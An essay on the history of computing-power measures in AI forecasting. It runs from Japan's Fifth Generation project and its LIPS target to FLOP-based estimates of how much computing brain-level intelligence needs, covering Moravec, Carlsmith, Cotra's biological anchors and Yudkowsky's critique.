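Chess programmers in the late 1970s measured how much a faster machine improved play. The Japanese committee that planned the Fifth Generation computer between 1979 and 1981 had no comparable measurement for reasoning, translation or conversation. It set a speed target in logical inferences per second (LIPS) and expected those abilities to follow. By 1992 the project's engineers had reached the lower end of the target range, but they had not built the conversing, translating computers that had made the project famous.

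### Three lines of logic programming

LIPS applies to one style of programming. In logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer deduces what follows from them. Warren (1979) described running a program in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, as a controlled form of logical deduction. A complete Prolog program can be as short as this:

```
parent(akiko, ben).
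parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts that Akiko is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Chie. The last line is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. The capital letters are blanks for the computer to fill in.

Suppose a user asks for Akiko's grandchildren by typing `grandparent(akiko, Z)`. The computer then works as follows:

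1. It matches the question with the left side of the rule, which sets X to Akiko and leaves two smaller questions.
2. It matches `parent(akiko, Y)` with the first fact, which sets Y to Ben.
3. It matches `parent(ben, Z)` with the second fact, which sets Z to Chie.

That makes three successful matches, or three inferences, and the answer is Chie. Before the last match, the computer may also have tried to match `parent(ben, Z)` with the fact about Akiko and failed. The strict definition of an inference doesn't count failed matches, although they take time too.

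To rate a machine in LIPS, engineers time a standard program. The manual of the logic-programming system ECLiPSe (2022) describes the usual one, called naive reverse, which turns a list of 30 items back to front. It reverses everything after the first item, then walks to the end of the result and attaches the first item there. For a list of n items this takes

inferences = (n + 1) + n(n + 1) ÷ 2

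where n + 1 counts the calls to the reversing rule and the rest is walking. With 30 items the total is 31 + 465 = 496.

A more efficient program reverses the same list by moving the items one at a time onto the front of a new list. It needs only 31 inferences, a sixteenth as many, but if a machine ran both programs at the same LIPS, its rating would not reflect the improvement. ECLiPSe's manual calls naive reverse "infamous" and warns that the result indicates little beyond the speed of list processing.

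### Why inference speed stood for intelligence

The planners had a reasonable argument for counting inferences. Expert systems, which reason from a store of rules about a subject, were then the most successful products of AI research. They could suggest medical diagnoses and predict the location of mineral deposits. If expertise consists of stored knowledge and inference, then more knowledge and faster inference should bring more expertise. Thornburg explained that speed was needed because a program has to scan its library of IFs for the one relevant to the problem, and the Japanese expected a very large library.

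Searching through chains of reasoning takes far more inferences. If ten rules could apply at every step, an exhaustive search of all chains of n steps takes about 10ⁿ inferences. In one second, a computer running at 100,000 LIPS can search all chains of five steps, and one running at a billion LIPS can search all chains of nine. The planned increase in speed would therefore have added four steps to a one-second search, much as a faster chess machine can search a few plies deeper.

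All this assumes that somebody has supplied the relevant rule. The family program above can't answer a question about Chie's children, whether it runs at 100 LIPS or a billion. LIPS measures how fast a machine reasons from the knowledge it has been given, but the argument from expert systems also required a measure of that knowledge.

There were also commercial reasons for this approach. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, traced the project to a coming surplus of chips that only consumers could absorb, so people without technical skills had to be able to use a computer. Japanese officials also feared a shortage of programmers, and a senior official of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) projected a large one by 1990, according to *The Japanese Threat*, a chapter in KubeDojo's online history of AI. A computer that reasoned from facts and rules might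 need less programming.

In January 1982, three months before the Fifth Generation project began, MITI started a separate eight-year programme for scientific supercomputers. Gaines gives its target as 10 billion FLOP/s. MITI measured the supercomputers' speed in arithmetic operations and the Fifth Generation machines' speed in inferences, and it hoped the Fifth Generation project would lead to AI. Today's language models spend nearly all their running time multiplying and adding numbers, which is the kind of work the supercomputer programme aimed to speed up.

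Picking FLOP as their measure would not have been enough for the planners. Their planned supercomputer, running at 10 billion FLOP/s, would have done about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations in a year. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The supercomputer would have needed about a million years to do that, so nobody in 1982 could have discovered the advantages of such a model by building one.

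### The plan and the money

JIPDEC, the semi-public body that ran the preliminary study for MITI, reported in its *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) that the committee held well over a hundred meetings before proposing a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. That speed was 1,000 to 10,000 times Thornburg's figure for the big computers of 1983.

Dividing the target by the number of processors gives 100,000 to 1 million LIPS each. Thornburg gave the lower figure as the speed of the best existing machines. The target therefore looks more like an estimate of the computing power engineers might manage to supply, by combining a thousand good computers, than of the power translation or conversation requires. The supply estimate was used in place of a requirement.

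The public statements promised much more than a target speed. Tohru Moto-oka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the project's main committee, promised in 1982 that the new machines would have enough intelligence "to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines). The magazine Creative Computing (1984) told its readers to expect computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions.

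MITI created the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work, in three stages:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | About ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | About ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | Complete prototype | About ¥24 billion |

The final stage ran a year longer than planned so that the researchers could evaluate and improve the system. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the total of about ¥54 billion to $417 million and counts around 100 young engineers. MITI had hoped for twice as much money. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, reports that MITI expected the computer companies to contribute, but they declined to put in money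 and lent researchers at the government's expense. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which was to build the hardware, seemed enthusiastic.

### From PSI to PIM

ICOT first needed a computer for its own researchers to write logic programs on. The Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI, was a workstation designed to match the world's fastest logic-programming system, a version of Prolog on a large American computer. PSI beat that target at about 35,000 LIPS, which suggests that Thornburg's figure of 100,000 for the big machines was too high. ICOT had about 100 PSIs made. The next model, PSI-II, had a cabinet one-sixth the size and reached 330,000 LIPS. JIPDEC attributes the tenfold gain mainly to a better compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and to improvements in the machine's design.

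Making many processors work together was harder, and it led the researchers to change the project's programming language. Prolog tries rules one at a time, and when a rule fails, it goes back and tries another. A parallel machine that did this would have to keep track of many half-finished alternatives across all its processors, and the researchers judged this too complicated to run efficiently.

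ICOT replaced Prolog with its own language, KL1. Each KL1 rule begins with a condition, and the computer waits until it has enough data to check the condition. JIPDEC's account compares this with a ticket machine, which takes the money and then waits for the customer to press a button. Once the computer picks a rule whose condition is satisfied, the choice is final, so processors can pass data to one another without having to undo a step. But KL1 lacked Prolog's automatic search for alternatives, one of the main attractions of logic programming, and ICOT's programmers had to devise techniques for programming the search themselves.

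The researchers tried KL1 on Multi-PSI, a set of PSI processors joined by a network, and then on the Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM. PIM was five machines with different designs. The largest, PIM/p, grouped its processors in clusters of eight that shared a memory, as *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* describes. All five ran PIMOS, an operating system that ICOT had written entirely in KL1.

| Machine | Processors | Reported speed |
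|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | 1 | 35,000 LIPS |
| PSI-II | 1 | 330,000 LIPS |
| PIM/m | 256 | More than 100 million LIPS at peak |
| PIM/p | 512 | About 250 million reductions per second |

The figure for PIM/p comes from ICOT's demonstration text, *Parallel Inference System*. A reduction is the KL1 counterpart of an inference, although it does somewhat less, since KL1 does not search. One processor performed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second when joining lists, which is most of the work in naive reverse. The text multiplies this rate by 512. The result holds only if no processor waits for another, and waiting was a serious problem because a basic operation took 10 to 100 times as long when it had to cross the network. A LIPS count includes slow and fast operations equally.

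JIPDEC conceded in its account that the peak "may be much reduced" in practical programs. One such program, which planned the wiring on a chip, ran 16 times as fast with 64 processors as with one, so three-quarters of the added power went to waste. With all 64, it took about as long as it did on a high-end general-purpose computer.

### What the project delivered

Whether the Fifth Generation project succeeded depends on which goals one uses to judge it. *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992) confirmed that the engineers had reached the goal of 100 million LIPS. They had also produced a parallel language, a working operating system and machines with hundreds of processors, though none with the planned thousand. They did not reach the upper target of a billion LIPS. ICOT forecast that one large cabinet would reach it by about 2000, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner,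 1993), which reproduced the forecast. ICOT based this on sequential speed per processor having quadrupled every three years, or doubled every 18 months.

The best result on a real problem came from MGTP, a theorem prover that solved an open problem in mathematics after three hours on a 256-processor PIM. Stickel, who works on theorem proving and had spent nine months at ICOT, estimated that a single processor would have needed a month. That is about 240 times as long, so nearly all 256 processors were doing useful work.

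Other programs lined up protein sequences and drew on stored legal cases and rules. But ICOT never produced the general translator or conversational partner described in the early publicity. Cusumano found in 1989 that ICOT had made limited progress on automatic programming and that its work on language was mostly studies of Japanese grammar and meaning. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" and that the government would give the software away to anyone who wanted it (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

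In the project's second year, McCarthy (1983) had anticipated this split in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*. He called the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that they would work. Common-sense knowledge and reasoning, however, required discoveries that nobody could schedule. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he learned that no one was.

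Another difficulty is that the project's highest target, a billion LIPS, was far below Moravec's 1976 estimate of the human nervous system's computing power. *Parallel Inference System* equates 250 million reductions per second with about 3,600 MIPS, or 14 instructions per reduction. At that rate the target comes to about 14,000 MIPS, while Moravec's estimate was roughly a million. A forecaster in 1982 who used that estimate and believed that only speed mattered would have found the target about 70 times too low. The comparison is rough because PIM's instructions were specially suited to logic.

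### Why the applications did not follow

Observers have offered at least four explanations, and they account for different parts of the outcome. Most of the 1992 evaluations come from foreign specialists in logic programming who had worked with ICOT or shared its approach. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a collection of personal retrospectives in *Communications of the ACM*, includes some contributors with the same background, along with ICOT's own Kazuhiro Fuchi and Koichi Furukawa. These writers had no reason to exaggerate the project's failings, so their criticisms deserve some weight.

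**Logic programming.** Cusumano notes that Prolog was powerful but hard to learn, and that few programmers had experience with it. Because ICOT wanted one family of languages for applications, the operating system and the hardware, a weakness in the language affected the whole project. Stickel nonetheless considered KL1 elegant and its use for an entire operating system a massive demonstration of what logic languages could do, and blamed industry's conservatism for the poor reception. The language's unpopularity explains why companies did not adopt the technology, but not why ICOT's own experts, who knew the language well, could not build a machine that conversed.

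An expert system relies on knowledge that people enter by hand. KubeDojo describes this knowledge as useful but labour-intensive to produce. A machine that could talk about anything would need vastly more of it than one that diagnoses infections. JIPDEC's director of research acknowledged in 1993 that experts did not expect AI to spread further in companies, because nobody had established good techniques for developing it.

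This explanation best fits the pattern of successes. A mathematical theorem follows from a short list of axioms, a wiring problem comes with a complete description of the chip, and a protein can be written as a string of letters. In each case the researchers could supply everything relevant in advance, and faster inference then helped. They could not do this for conversation or translation. However, the evaluators said much less about knowledge than about hardware and markets, so the argument depends on comparing the applications, not on a finding that any of them reported.

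**Special hardware.** Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, reported that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure. Stickel explained the economics. A processor built for one language can beat a general-purpose processor on that language, but its maker has to spread the development costs over a small market. Sales of a mass-market chip pay for improving it year after year, until it becomes competitive even on tasks it does not suit. (American makers of specialised AI computers met the same problem.)

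ICOT eventually acted on this view. Its large programs needed a PSI or a PIM to run, so hardly anyone outside ICOT could use the software it was giving away. A two-year follow-on project, begun in April 1993, moved KL1 to ordinary computers running Unix by developing KLIC, a system that translated KL1 programs into the widely used language C. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) then compared KLIC with the dedicated machines it was meant to replace.

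With ordinary processors, ICOT would have avoided much of this trouble and its software might have spread further, but its programs would still have lacked common sense. The choice of hardware explains the commercial failure but not the missing abilities. Stickel also pointed out that no more suitable computer was on the market when ICOT needed one, and that the special processors did make KL1 faster.

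Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, concluded that ICOT's applications had shown its approach to be practical but not superior, as supporters had hoped it would be. One reason was that the parallel inference machines were so new in June 1992 that researchers had hardly experimented with them. But Shapiro put more weight on the "artificial setup" in which researchers, rather than people who needed the applications, had developed them. According to KubeDojo, another evaluator, H. Gallaire, similarly criticized the project for having little real-world use and little direct effect on manufacturers.

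The way MITI organised the project made this likely. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, argued that ICOT could not maximise both its scientific and its industrial output because it had a fixed deadline and staff on temporary loan from industry. A user would also have noticed early that a faster machine did not translate text any better, but an engineer timing list operations would not.

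### The researchers' reply

Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research, objected to how people judged the Fifth Generation project. Asked in 1984 about its benefits so far, he told Creative Computing that its purpose was basic technology and that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project. According to KubeDojo, he said in 1992 that the 1981 conference and early reports had given the world an exaggerated picture of the project, and that the planners had dropped machine translation and most work on pattern recognition from their practical goals before it began. *Preface*, by Uchida and Fuchi, describes the aim as combining parallel processing with knowledge processing in a prototype so that researchers could evaluate the new technologies objectively.

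Outsiders exaggerated the project's importance. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose book introduced it to many American readers, predicted that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would fall behind without a comparable effort. McCarthy's review complained that the wider debate used "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive. American researchers also stood to gain from the alarm, since the Japanese threat was a good argument for funding AI at home.

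The reply is only partly convincing. Moto-oka, who promised intelligence to match a human being's, chaired the project's main committee. As late as 1989, Cusumano listed conversation in natural language and programming by people without special training among the software's specified functions. Fuchi's narrower plan seems to have coexisted with the grander one, and ICOT never fully withdrew the claims that had made it famous.

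If one accepts the reply in full, the project looks better as research but is less useful for forecasting. ICOT trained engineers, published openly and, in Stickel's judgement, contributed as much as other research centres. On that account, however, 100 million LIPS was a goal for testing parallel machines and did not indicate when computers would understand people. Observers abroad who treated the hardware schedule as a schedule for machine intelligence had made that inference themselves.

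### Does FLOP have the same fault?

Like an inference, a FLOP is a unit of effort. Take two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and a list v of 1,000 numbers. A program can calculate their product in either of two orders:

| Order of calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| (A × B) × v | About 2 billion |
| A × (B × v) | About 4 million |

The answers are identical apart from tiny rounding errors, but the wasteful program does 500 times as many FLOP, just as naive reverse does 16 times as many inferences as a sensible program. Modern chess programs, which play better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions, are a larger example. The number of FLOP a task requires therefore always depends on the method used.

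Developers use FLOP more sensibly than engineers used LIPS in one respect. A LIPS rating came from a toy program that had no practical use, whereas training compute counts the operations in an actual training run. The company pays for every hour of chip time, so it has a strong incentive to remove waste. The count measures effort spent on the real task, although it doesn't measure success.

The size of the unit is less settled than its name suggests. Computers store numbers in different lengths, and a shorter number takes less circuitry, memory and time. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. That would ruin many scientific simulations, but language models tolerate it well. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, at roughly these speeds:

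| Number format | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 trillion |
| 16-bit | 990 trillion |
| 8-bit | 1,980 trillion |

All three figures describe the same chip. The fastest is about 30 times the slowest, or nearly five doublings. A forecaster who compares an old chip's speed in 32-bit operations with a new chip's speed in 8-bit operations adds more than seven years of progress to the trend line, assuming an 18-month doubling time. Some of that gain is real, because developers do now train with shorter numbers. But they have already made this switch, and they cannot keep shortening numbers for long, because the next halving leaves 4 bits and a number needs at least one.

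Advertised speeds can be even higher. Nvidia's H100 can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a prescribed pattern. The company's headline figures for the chip include the skipped operations, which doubles the advertised speed.

The type of chip matters as well. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures come from circuits that only multiply tables of numbers. A program that spends its time following rules or searching through alternatives cannot use these circuits, so the chip is far slower for such a program. An H100 resembles PIM because its designers made it extremely fast at the operations that one style of AI needs. It outperforms every computer of the 1990s by a huge margin in FLOP/s, but that measure is a poor guide to how fast it would run Prolog.

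FLOP shares several of the weaknesses of LIPS, but it has the large advantage that scaling laws relate it to a measured result, a language model's prediction error. ICOT's engineers mostly measured how much faster the same program reached the same answer on more processors. For protein alignment, they also scored the quality of the answer, and found that it improved when they added simulated annealing, a search procedure that keeps trying changes to a solution. Plotting that score against the number of inferences would have given them a small scaling law.

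However, the measured relation between FLOP and ability holds only for models with similar designs, trained in similar ways on similar data. Curves fitted to pretraining already miss the gains from reinforcement learning. If a different method replaced today's neural networks, old FLOP figures would be of little use for predicting its abilities, just as PIM's speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS) is of little use for predicting those of a language model. A forecaster who gives a requirement in FLOP should therefore state the method, the number format and the measurements that link the operations to the ability.

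The Fifth Generation researchers could have run a similar test of their unit with little effort. By the later 1980s they had two workstations, PSI-I and PSI-II, that differed about tenfold in speed. They could have run the same translation program on both, with a fixed time per sentence, and asked a translator to score the results. If the faster machine's translations had scored no better, the case for another thousandfold increase in speed would have looked much weaker.

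## Estimating how much computing human-level intelligence needs

ICOT's planners based their speed target on what engineers might be able to build, and DARPA based one on a robot that already worked, though very slowly. Neither method gives a requirement for general intelligence, because nobody had a slow but generally intelligent program to time. The human brain was the only working example, so forecasters tried to estimate the requirement from it. The statistician I. J. Good did this as early as 1970. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Good started from an existing estimate of about 10¹² neurons, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years.

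Moravec's 1998 estimate goes into more detail, and it is short enough to check line by line.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because biologists understood it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. Its 100 million or so neurons do more than record light. They compare brightness between neighbouring points and between one moment and the next, which picks out edges and movement. The results travel to the brain along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as the output of one edge or motion detector and calculated as follows:

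1. One image takes a million detections, one per fibre.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so an image costs 100 million instructions.
3. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, which makes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, so it is worth 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

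This was Moravec's third figure. In a 2004 account of the revisions, Moravec explained where each one came from:

| Period | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Compare switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits | 10¹² |
| 1980s, for *Mind Children* | Retina at 10⁹, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| 1998 | Retina at 10⁹, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |

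Moravec used the same figure for the retina in the last two rows. The tenfold increase came entirely from a new multiplier, which he adopted because brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

The neuron-based multiplier was also uncertain. Scaling from 10⁹ to 10¹³ assumes that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, or 10¹², the number Good had used. The 1998 article gives the brain 10¹¹ neurons. If Moravec had scaled by that count, he would have got 10¹², the same as his estimate in the 1970s. Choosing between neurons and volume therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 100, or about ten years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months.

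### Testing the estimate

The journal that published the article also ran a debate about it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, and the other commentators raised several.

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, doubted that the retina is typical neural tissue, because it is highly optimised and repetitive and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec conceded that the retina is "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he had known of one with a convincing computer equivalent. He thought the error could go either way, and a sample of one tissue isn't enough to tell which. Because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into it, which would make the brain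 estimate too high. Or the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, may have evolved better designs, which would make the estimate too low.

Sandberg also preferred counting neurons to measuring volume. This lowers the estimate, though he thought it might raise it by one or two orders of magnitude. If the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, the estimate is 1 million to 10 million MIPS, below Moravec's figure. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two of half the size, so it should maximize computing per cubic centimetre rather than per cell. A neuron with ten thousand connections might do as much computing as fifty small ones.

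That is a fair argument for using volume, but the volumes look wrong. The article describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, 1/30,000 of the brain's volume, so the ratio of 100,000 implies an area of about a third of a square centimetre. Anatomists usually put the area of the adult human retina at about 11 square centimetres. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the ratio drops to about 2,700 and the brain estimate to about 2.7 million MIPS, nearly 40 times lower. At an 18-month doubling time, the correction would make the forecast date almost eight years earlier.

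The claim that 100 instructions do the work of one detector is harder to check, and it depends partly on the programmer. In the 1976 essay, Moravec first estimated that matching the human visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s, then cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He also noted that a program written in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as the same program written by hand in machine code.

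A program that finds edges may also leave out things the retina does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives estimates of this type less weight, partly for that reason. Some newer estimates for the retina are based on deep neural networks that model how its neurons respond, and these are higher than Moravec's. Carlsmith treats them as even weaker evidence. A network that reproduces a cell's responses in detail may well do more computation than the task requires.

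Starting from a tissue's function has the advantage that the estimate doesn't depend on knowing how each neuron works. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that tiny structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that the estimate assumed nothing about single neurons. It is based on the retina's output, so it already includes any mechanism that contributes to that output, unless the retina produces something that nobody yet suspects.

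Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS, so this matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the match adds little support, because the ratio describes what computer buyers find convenient, and Moravec himself listed machines that depart from it widely.

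### Counting the parts instead

Kurzweil built an estimate from the brain's components:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, so with an 18-month doubling time, the predicted date is eleven years later. Sandberg reached a similar number in his commentary by a different method. He grouped the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, each linked to about 1% of the others. That makes 10¹⁴ links, and at 100 signals per second each, they carry 10¹⁶ signals per second. Moravec objected that such counts measure how busy the brain is, and that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

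The firing rate accounts for most of Kurzweil's gap with Moravec. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses an average of about one signal per second for each synapse. Put that into Kurzweil's formula in place of 200, and the result is 10¹⁴, exactly Moravec's number. (The exact match is luck, since Alexander also assumes ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and gets 10¹⁵.)

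Carlsmith compared both approaches in 2020. His training was in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly in neuroscience. A large part of the uncertainty concerns how much detail a model of a neuron needs. The table gives his rough figures for calculating when the brain's neurons fire:

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 10¹³ |
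| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows currents through the cell membrane | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of a neuron's branches and channels | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

The rows span eleven orders of magnitude, and neuroscientists have no agreed way to choose among them. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was already more detailed than necessary to match the brain's abilities. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

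Physics supports a ceiling of roughly that size. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not think the argument was conclusive, but he found arguments of this kind persuasive.

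Moravec's 10¹⁴ lies inside Carlsmith's range and a factor of ten below its middle, which is a good result for a calculation that started with a small piece of tissue. But the agreement is limited evidence for Moravec's figure, because the range is wide enough to include Kurzweil's as well. Carlsmith also estimated how much computing would be enough, given the right software. The minimum needed could be far lower, as it turned out to be in chess.

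The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows that researchers can have ample computing power and still be far from the right software. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at the highest rate in the table, 302 neurons need only about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which about thirty chips costing around $10,000 each could supply in 2020. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

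### The cost of learning

The chip in that comparison, Nvidia's V100, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By Moravec's estimate, anyone with $10,000 in 2020 could buy the computing power of a human brain, but nobody had a program that would make the chip think like a human.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, had warned of this in the 1998 commentaries. He was surprised by the emphasis on speed, since the Fifth Generation project had advertised its logical inferences per second (LIPS) and "not much came out of it". He thought the right structure was necessary as well as speed. Hanson argued that if an AI program is limited by how much it knows, a faster computer won't make it cleverer at the same rate. Moravec agreed that intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed, and he proposed to acquire that knowledge by evolving robots in stages, much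 as animals had evolved.

Today's AI gets its knowledge from training, which takes a lot of computing itself. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises images. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times as many, because they had to run it on a huge number of pictures and adjust its parameters as they went. A forecast that counts only the computing needed to run a model leaves out training, and this is the largest omission in the forecasts of the 1990s.

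The simplest repair is to let the machine learn for as long as a person does. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

10¹⁴ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations

That is roughly the training compute of GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but was far less capable than a 32-year-old. Either the brain computes faster than Moravec thought, or a machine needs far more experience than a person does, or evolution has already done much of the learning before a person is born.

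Moravec did account for the computing that learning requires, by leaving it to factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power. If the robot runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second, the factory computer runs at 10¹⁷ and performs a lifetime's 10²³ operations in twelve days. On these assumptions, learning hardly delays the forecast. The mistake was to assume that a machine would learn about as efficiently as a person. GPT-3 trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text, and a person who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 30,000 years to hear that much.

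### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's biological anchors method, which Alexander's essay explains step by step, gives six estimates of the training compute. Cotra took Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶, assuming that human designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. At about ten operations per second for each parameter, a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s has 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Cotra then used scaling laws from existing models to estimate how much training a network of that size needs.

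The answer depends on the effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act before it can learn whether it acted well. A slot machine player finds out in a second, while the founder of a company may have to wait ten years. If each lesson lasts 1,000 times as long, it takes 1,000 times as much computing, so Cotra used three versions of the neural-network anchor. The figures below are the rounded ones in Alexander's essay.

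| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A machine learns as efficiently as a person | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome holds, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
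| Evolution | Developers repeat all the computing that nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because of the 10% that Cotra set aside in case every anchor is far too low.

The jump from the lifetime anchor to the short-horizon network comes almost entirely from learning efficiency. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough for 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about three million years, which is 100,000 times as much as a 32-year-old has had. Cotra was extrapolating from what neural networks actually needed, absurd as the figure sounds. Nobody had measured anything that supported the lifetime anchor, so the low weight on it was reasonable.

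The evolution figure is a product of three guesses. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, about 10²⁰ of them are alive at any moment, and each performs about 10⁵ FLOP/s. The last guess treats every animal as a nematode, since larger animals are too few to affect the total. Cotra uses evolution to estimate how much computing might be needed. Moravec had used it in his replies to Hanson to argue that engineers could hope to succeed by trial and error, since nature had needed no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments.

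The evolution anchor requires 17 orders of magnitude more computing than the lifetime anchor, a gap that takes 85 years to close if computing doubles every 18 months. In Cotra's model, the supply of computing grows faster than that for several decades because companies also spend more, and three-quarters of the weight falls on requirements between 10³⁰ and 10³⁶. The model's median date is 2052. When Alexander used weights he preferred and more pessimistic assumptions about spending and hardware prices, the median moved only to about 2065.

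That stability is not evidence, because none of the weights comes from data. Even the allowance for inefficient human designs had a questionable basis, as David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in a comment that *Open Thread 422* (2026) reproduces. One of Cotra's inputs was an estimate that human technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although AI algorithms in those years would be very different.

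### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and his successors, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that whichever anchor a forecaster chooses, brains and machines use computing too differently for one to show how much the other needs. The brain consumes about 20 watts, yet no one would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction looks silly because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks the computing comparison seems reasonable only because people don't know how the brain uses computation.

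Some of the known differences between brains and chips are in speed and parallelism. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second can take at most about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take a billion steps in a row in that time. One fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't possible in general, because each step may need the result of the step before. Yudkowsky concluded that a builder who really understood intelligence could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses.

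This shows the direction of the error but not its size. In Yudkowsky's account, the date human-level AI arrives depends on the computing available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but Moravec could not have learned the third from another decade of studying the retina.

The argument applies most strongly to the evolution anchor. This anchor is appealing because it requires no understanding of intelligence, so any understanding researchers gain will reduce the computing needed. The estimate is therefore much more likely to be too high than too low, and a wide range centered on it will still be centered too high.

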